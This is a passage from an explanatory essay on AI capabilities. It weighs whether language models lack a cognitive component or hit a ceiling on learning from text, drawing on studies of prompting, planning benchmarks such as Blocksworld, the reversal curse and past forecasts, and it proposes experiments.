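*Ill-structured* problems are case analyses, design tasks and dilemmas. The average gain across all 15 models and all problem types was only 0.9 points. Following a long plan while solving a problem is itself demanding, and one very small model lost 13 points.

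The gains for the stronger models suggest that they had abilities they weren't using. A prompt doesn't change the weights, so if a model can weigh competing values when the prompt tells it to, it already had that ability. Takeshi Kojima and colleagues found something similar in 2022 when they added "Let's think step by step" to arithmetic questions. The accuracy of a version of GPT-3 on one test rose from 18% to 79%.

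But Li and colleagues compared their instructions only with no instructions, so the gains could have other explanations. Any long, detailed prompt might have helped by making the model reason more carefully. Dilemmas had the longest instructions, at 1,215 words, and also the largest gain. A better test would include instructions of the same length with the steps in a poor order.

The scoring raises another doubt. Dilemmas have no correct answer, so GPT-4.1 compared each response with one by Claude Sonnet 4.5, which also wrote the instructions. The instructions could have made the responses more like Claude's without making them better. This is less of a concern for problems with known answers, and the strongest models still gained 5.9 points on the well-structured ones.

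The instructions also supplied part of the reasoning, because the researchers had already sorted the problems by type and picked a strategy for each, as a controller would. The result therefore fits the idea that these models lacked control, but it doesn't show that they could have chosen the strategies themselves.

*Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) looked for the same thing inside the network. It paired a *base model*, which has had only pretraining, with a reasoning model trained further from it. At each point, the researchers used the reasoning model to choose the kind of step that should come next, such as checking a result, and nudged the base model's internal activity towards it. When the reasoning model had been trained by reinforcement learning, this recovered roughly 76% of the performance difference between the two models. Models trained to copy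 another model's reasoning seem to have learned something different.

If that is right, much of what reinforcement learning teaches a model is when to use skills it already learned in pretraining. Control would then have been missing after pretraining, but further training supplied much of it without adding a new component to the network. This also counts against the idea that base models reason poorly because of a limit on what text can teach, since the skills were already in the weights. The remaining gap may be narrower in the leading models of late 2026, which are larger than the models in both studies and have had much more reinforcement learning.

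### An idle mind

The pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen thinks models also lack the daydreaming people do when they have no task. In the 2025 essay *LLM Daydreaming*, Gwern suggests that one reason models had not made a single breakthrough, despite knowing so much, is that they do nothing between requests. A person's brain stays active at rest, particularly in a group of areas called the *default mode network*, and people often have ideas in the shower or on a walk.

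Gwern proposes a *day-dreaming loop*. A program keeps picking two random concepts from memory, and a model looks for a non-obvious connection between them. A second model, the critic, discards uninteresting connections. The program adds the rest to memory, where it can combine them with other concepts. Gwern expects this to be expensive because nearly all pairs produce nothing interesting.

The critic is the hard part of the loop. With 100,000 concepts there are about 5 billion pairs. If one pair in a million contains a valuable idea, there are 5,000 valuable pairs. A critic that catches all of them but also accepts one worthless pair in 10,000 would accept about 500,000 worthless pairs, so only about 1% of what it keeps would be valuable. The loop would need a far more accurate critic, and judging research ideas is one of the things models do worst.

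The essay describes the loop without testing it, and its premise is now out of date. An OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture while working on a problem it had been given. The disproof is the sort of insight the loop is supposed to produce, so an idle process is evidently not necessary for such insights. Mathematics also has an unusually good critic in the proof checker.

The proposal still makes sense for finding questions that nobody has thought to ask. The models' weakness at choosing questions in Hall and Myers's test fits Gwern's idea, but poor judgement would produce the same result. Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by giving one model the same computing time with each of two methods, random pairing and simply trying to think of good questions. Experts would rate the questions without knowing which method produced them. If pairing produced no better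 questions, the weakness would probably lie in the critic.

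## Which tests can tell a missing part from a ceiling, and how have past claims fared?

The daydreaming comparison would change only how a model looks for questions, keeping the model and its computing time the same. Most other comparisons in this debate change several things at once, so supporters of either explanation can claim that the result supports their view.

### Five kinds of test

The most direct test is to add a part to a model without changing its weights or giving it new facts. OpenAI did this when it let GPT-5.6 Sol keep its earlier reasoning in the ARC games. A higher score is evidence against a ceiling, but an unchanged score shows only that this part, added in this way, wasn't enough.

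Even a rise in score can be ambiguous. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness that the company Poetiq built for the older ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which uses feedback to improve an answer step by step. With it, Gemini 3 Pro's score rose from 31% to 54%, while the cost per puzzle rose from $0.81 to $31. The harness may have supplied a missing part, or it may just have allowed more tries. If tries were independent, a checker that could spot the right answer among two of them would reach 1 − 0.69² = 52%. Separating the two effects would require spending the same $31 per puzzle on the model without the harness, for example by letting it vote among many answers.

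Removing a part from a trained system shows what that system depends on. But a network trained with the part may have adapted to it, and might have learned to manage without it otherwise. Removing the part before training is therefore more informative.

Researchers have to train matched models to measure what senses contribute, one with images or interaction and one without, using the same network, amount of data and later training. Xu and colleagues compared GPT-3.5 with GPT-4, which differed in much more than images. Developers of leading models rarely train matched pairs because they would have to pay for a second model that may turn out worse.

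Training the same design on more text is a less conclusive test. If scores rise, the model had not reached its ceiling, but a plateau can have causes other than a ceiling, as the multiplication networks showed.

Finally, people who lack a part can show whether reasoning requires it. Blind people reason well about colour, Henry Molaison could follow an argument without forming new memories, and some people with severe aphasia can solve logic problems. One such case is enough to refute the claim that reasoning always needs the missing part. But these people have the rest of a human brain, which may make up for the loss in ways a language model can't.

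### What can go wrong

A model may pass a test because its developers trained it on similar tasks. Keeping the questions secret stops a model from memorising them, but Chollet and colleagues argue that this is no longer enough, because a model with enough practice on one kind of puzzle can solve secret puzzles of that kind and still fail on a new kind. They concluded in January 2026 that models' reasoning was tied to what they knew in a way that people's is not. Models' success at the ARC games later that year is evidence against this, though those games had also been partly public for months.

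The harness can also give a model help that is easy to miss. One check is to run the same harness on unrelated tasks. The refinement harnesses that Chollet and colleagues had seen were specific to one kind of task, which suggests that their designers had done some of the thinking.

A model may also acquire a skill in a different way from people. Having the skill refutes a claim that models can't do something, but not a claim about how they do it.

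When several things change at once, testing every combination can separate their effects. Two changes, such as better memory and better weights, require four runs: neither change, each change alone, and both together. Without the single-change runs, nobody can tell whether one change produced the whole effect or whether each needed the other.

### Why a success proves more than a failure

A claim that language models can never do something applies to future models too, so one model that does it refutes the claim, but failures by the models tested so far can't prove it.

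In a 2022 interview (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Yann LeCun*), LeCun recalled that in the mid-2000s the convolutional networks he had helped invent did worse at recognising images than methods with more hand-built features. The image collections were too small and the computers too slow, and the networks overtook those methods once both had improved. An observer at the time could have mistaken the poor results for a limit of the networks themselves.

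People drew the same kind of conclusion about language models. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus collected questions that GPT-2 got wrong and took them as evidence that training on text was not enough. In Astral Codex Ten's *My Bet*, Scott Alexander put the same questions to a later version of GPT-3, along with similar new ones to check whether OpenAI had added Marcus's examples by hand. He found no sign that it had done so. In *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, Marcus replied that some of the specific examples had been fixed but the general problems, such as physical and social reasoning, had not.

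Correcting one failure doesn't prove that a model has the general ability, which is why Alexander tried new questions. But it's hard to test whether "the general problems" have been solved unless someone says beforehand which results would count. Astral Codex Ten's *somewhat contra marcus on ai scaling* describes the underlying argument as inferring, from mistakes no human would make, that models lack a skill called world-modelling. Alexander doubts that people have a tidy world model either, so silly mistakes alone don't show that a model lacks a separate component.

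Failures still count for something. Suppose we think there is a 50% chance of a ceiling and that, without one, each new design has a 10% chance of succeeding. If ten different designs fail, the probability of a ceiling becomes

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9^10) ≈ 74%.

That assumes the designs fail independently. Ten similar transformers trained on the same web pages would tend to fail together, so their ten failures might provide little more evidence than a single failure, which raises the probability only to 53%.

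### The object on the table

In the same 2022 interview, LeCun asked listeners to imagine putting an object on a table and pushing the table. Everyone knows that the object moves too. He believed that no text in the world explains this, and that a text-trained model, even a "GPT 5000", was therefore "never gonna learn about this".

GPT-4 could answer such questions easily a year later, as Leopold Aschenbrenner pointed out in the 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. Strictly, this doesn't refute the claim, because GPT-4 had also learned from images. But models trained only on text already knew a fair amount about everyday physics. In 2020, GPT-3 chose the better of two ways to do a household task 83% of the time on a test called PIQA, where people get about 95% and guessing gives 50%. (OpenAI warned that some of the questions might have been in its training text.)

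LeCun was probably wrong to look for a sentence that states the rule. Text can also teach a rule by describing its consequences, as in a story where someone pushes a trolley and the glasses on it rattle. The improvement doesn't seem to have required a new component. It probably came from larger models, more text and training to answer questions, but nobody separated their effects.

The original question is now a poor test because the interview transcript is on the web and gives the answer. A better test would vary the question, for example by asking about a phone on a rug that someone drags across the floor, or a cup on a sheet of paper that someone snatches away, in which case the cup mostly stays where it is.

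LeCun's broader argument doesn't depend on the table example. In *Highlights from Lex Fridman's interview of Yann LeCun*, which covers a later conversation, he uses physical tasks instead. He says models can pass the bar exam, but no computer can learn to clear a dinner table and fill the dishwasher as easily as a ten-year-old. His general claim about learning from text alone is much harder to test than the table example.

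### Can language models plan?

Blocksworld is an old toy problem in AI in which a hand moves one block at a time to build a particular arrangement of stacks. Suppose block C sits on A, B stands alone, and the goal is a tower with A on top, B in the middle and C at the bottom. The hand has to put C on the table, then B on C, then A on B. Putting A on B is part of the goal, but the hand can't do it first because C is on top of A.

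Karthik Valmeekam, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues at Arizona State University built *PlanBench* (2022) to test models on such problems. In *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023), GPT-3, InstructGPT and BLOOM did poorly on problems with at most five blocks. In a preliminary study, people found the shortest plan 70% of the time.

The researchers also disguised the problem by replacing its words with misleading ones, such as "attack" for picking up a block. The rules stay the same, so the disguise makes no difference to a conventional planning program. A follow-up with the same title, *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023), reports one set of tests in which two models solved 75 and 12 of 600 ordinary problems, but only 17 and 1 of the disguised ones. This suggested the models were using familiar phrases rather than working out plans. Kambhampati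 concluded that language models can't plan by themselves and should suggest ideas to a program that can check them.

OpenAI's o1 models did much better in 2024. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024) found that they solved 247 of 600 disguised problems, or about 41%. When random strings replaced the words, they solved 37%. The conventional planner solved every problem in about a quarter of a second, while o1 took over a minute on average. The title puts o1 in a new category, "large reasoning models". But o1 is also a language model, so the claim that language models can't plan now covers only some of them.

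Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, made the test much harder. They wrote new problems with up to 477 blocks and did not let the models use tools. A separate program checked every plan. The table gives the number of Blocksworld problems solved out of 45.

| System | Plain | Disguised with random strings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
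| GPT-4.1 | 3 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 19 | 3 |
| GPT-5 | 21 | 12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28 | 25 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 35 | 39 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 34 | 31 |
| Scorpion Maidu (conventional planner) | 29 | 29 |

Gemini 3 Pro solved more problems with the disguise than without it, so differences of a few problems probably mean little. Across eight kinds of planning problem, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of 360 without the disguise and 231 with it. Scorpion Maidu, which won a category of the 2023 planning competition, solved 234 with a limit of 30 minutes per problem.

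More text doesn't seem to have made the difference. GPT-4.1 was trained on a great deal of text but without long reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, and it solved almost nothing. Corrêa and colleagues think GPT-5's large improvement probably came from that kind of reinforcement learning. Such training also teaches a model to write out long chains of thought, where it can keep track of the blocks. The change was therefore partly in training and partly in what the system could do while running.

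Some of the success may come from practice on similar tasks. In its written reasoning, Gemini 3.1 Pro often identified Blocksworld behind the random strings. But it never identified four other kinds of problem, and the disguise reduced its total on these only from 141 to 134. Conventional planners are still far cheaper to run and much better at finding the shortest plan, which this test didn't require.

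### The reversal curse

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, trained models on invented facts such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'" and then asked who directed the film, which reverses the order of the training sentence. The largest version of GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, answered such reversed questions correctly 0.1% of the time or less, and the correct name was no more probable than a random one. When the question followed the training order, the model gave the right name 96.7% of the time for facts that began with the description.

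GPT-4 showed a similar pattern with real facts. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time but, given the parent's name, could name the celebrity only 33% of the time. Larger models, more examples and rewordings of each fact didn't help, and neither did training on other facts stated in both orders.

The failure is strange because the forward fact determines the reverse one. If A is the name and B the description, probability theory links the two directions:

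P(A | B) = P(B | A) × P(A) / P(B).

A consistent reasoner that learns to expect B after A must also come to expect A when it sees B. But training a language model on "A is B" adjusts its weights to predict B from A, and nothing in the update requires them to predict A from B. A model's failure to reverse a fact is therefore not evidence of a ceiling on what text can teach, because the text contained all the necessary information. GPT-4 could easily reverse a fact when the sentence was in its context window.

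Berglund and colleagues said that a different training setup might avoid the problem. According to Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, later research came to treat it as a fundamental limit of models that read from left to right. Several groups have since reduced it in different ways:

- *More of the right text.* Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, explain that the problem persists even with trillions of tokens because most facts are rare, so a model may see them in only one order. They trained on each text forwards and backwards, keeping names intact, and scores on reversed questions improved greatly.
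- *A different design.* Masked diffusion models learn to fill in blanks anywhere in a text, so the same sentence can train them to predict its beginning from its end. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) examines why this helps.
- *Text that adds no facts.* Ma and colleagues added sentences such as "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice". A model with a billion weights then answered about half of the reversed questions, up from almost none. It did so nearly every time when the names were single-token numbers, but only 10% of the time when they were three tokens long.

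In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) studied what such a fix changes inside the network. They hid parts of each sentence during training and made the models fill them in. On a test with invented celebrities, two models then answered 86% and 45% of reversed questions correctly. When they never hid the name, and so never trained the model to produce it, the score fell to 0%. The forward and reverse versions of a fact were also no closer together inside the network than many unrelated facts. The models seem to have stored two separate facts instead of learning that one implies the other.

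The models gained the skill without the general rule that people presumably use. Coda-Forno and colleagues suggest designing networks that tie the two directions together, which would treat the problem as an architectural limit. In everyday use, a search engine or a file of notes avoids the problem by putting the fact in the context window. The experiments on fixes used small models, so they don't show how often the leading models of 2026 still fail.

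### Forecasts that were too optimistic

Predictions that machines would soon match people have often failed too. In 1965, Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. In 1999, the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted that by 2010 robots as big as people would dust, deliver packages and take out the garbage. Robot vacuum cleaners went on sale in 2002, but general-purpose household robots are still uncommon, and GPT-6.2 Astra can't load a simulated washing machine.

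Forecasts about self-driving cars were more specific. Elon Musk said in 2016 that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017, and in 2019 that over a million Tesla robotaxis would be on the road the next year. Ford planned to have cars without steering wheels in ride services by 2021. None of this happened on time. In 2024, General Motors stopped funding the robotaxis of its subsidiary Cruise.

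These forecasters often treated a good demonstration as proof that the rest was near. In 1995, a computer steered a Carnegie Mellon University car for 98% of a trip across the United States. A person had to steer the remaining 50-plus miles, any of which could have ended in a crash. American drivers have about one fatal accident per 100 million miles. In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated that a self-driving fleet would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it was at least as safe as human drivers. Google's easy questions show the same gap between what a model can do at its best and what it does reliably.

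The delays don't prove that anything is impossible either. Waymo's cars carry passengers without a driver in several American cities, using detailed maps and many sensors. In the comments on the forum post *At least an equal level of data efficiency*, one person distrusts companies' claims about safety, while another cites Waymo's published crash data and concludes that the approach works without general intelligence, although keeping to mapped areas made the problem easier. This workaround disproves the claim that computers can't drive, but not LeCun's claim that they can't learn to drive as quickly as a teenager.

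### Three experiments that would help

One test is to remove a fact from the training text. Researchers could delete every passage in which one thing carries another, train a text-only model on the rest, and ask it what happens to an object on a table, rug or trolley when the thing beneath it moves. A second model with the same design would learn from the full text. If LeCun is right that text must state such facts for a model to learn them, the first model should keep failing however much other text it gets. If models can work out physics from indirect evidence, it should catch up with the second as it grows, especially if it can reason at length. The experiment is affordable because it doesn't need a leading model, but the filter would have to catch nearly every relevant passage.

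One test would train three matched models, the first on text, the second on the same text plus video, and the third on the same text plus a simulated world in which it chooses its own actions. The video would be a recording of what the third model saw, like the view of the kitten in the carriage. All three would get the same later training and the same harness, and researchers would repeat the experiment at several model sizes.

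If learning from text has a ceiling, the text-only model should stay behind at every size, at least on physical tasks. Comparing the other two models would show whether recordings are enough or a learner has to act. LeCun expects acting to matter for learning what one's own actions cause. If the strong claim is right and all reasoning needs a body, the third model should also be better at contracts and proofs. If the missing part is memory or control, all three should do about equally well on contracts and proofs, and improve by similar amounts when researchers add that part.

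One test would give new human employees and two copies of a model the same assignments and feedback for six months at an invented company whose customers and habits don't appear in the training text. Lessons from the first month would matter in the sixth. One copy of the model would only keep notes, while the other would also update its weights from its work.

If Patel is right, the people should pull ahead of the copy with notes, while the copy that changes its weights should stay closer to them. If notes are enough, there should be little difference between the two copies. If learning from text is the limit, both copies should level off at about the same level, well below the people, even though both keep a full record of the work.
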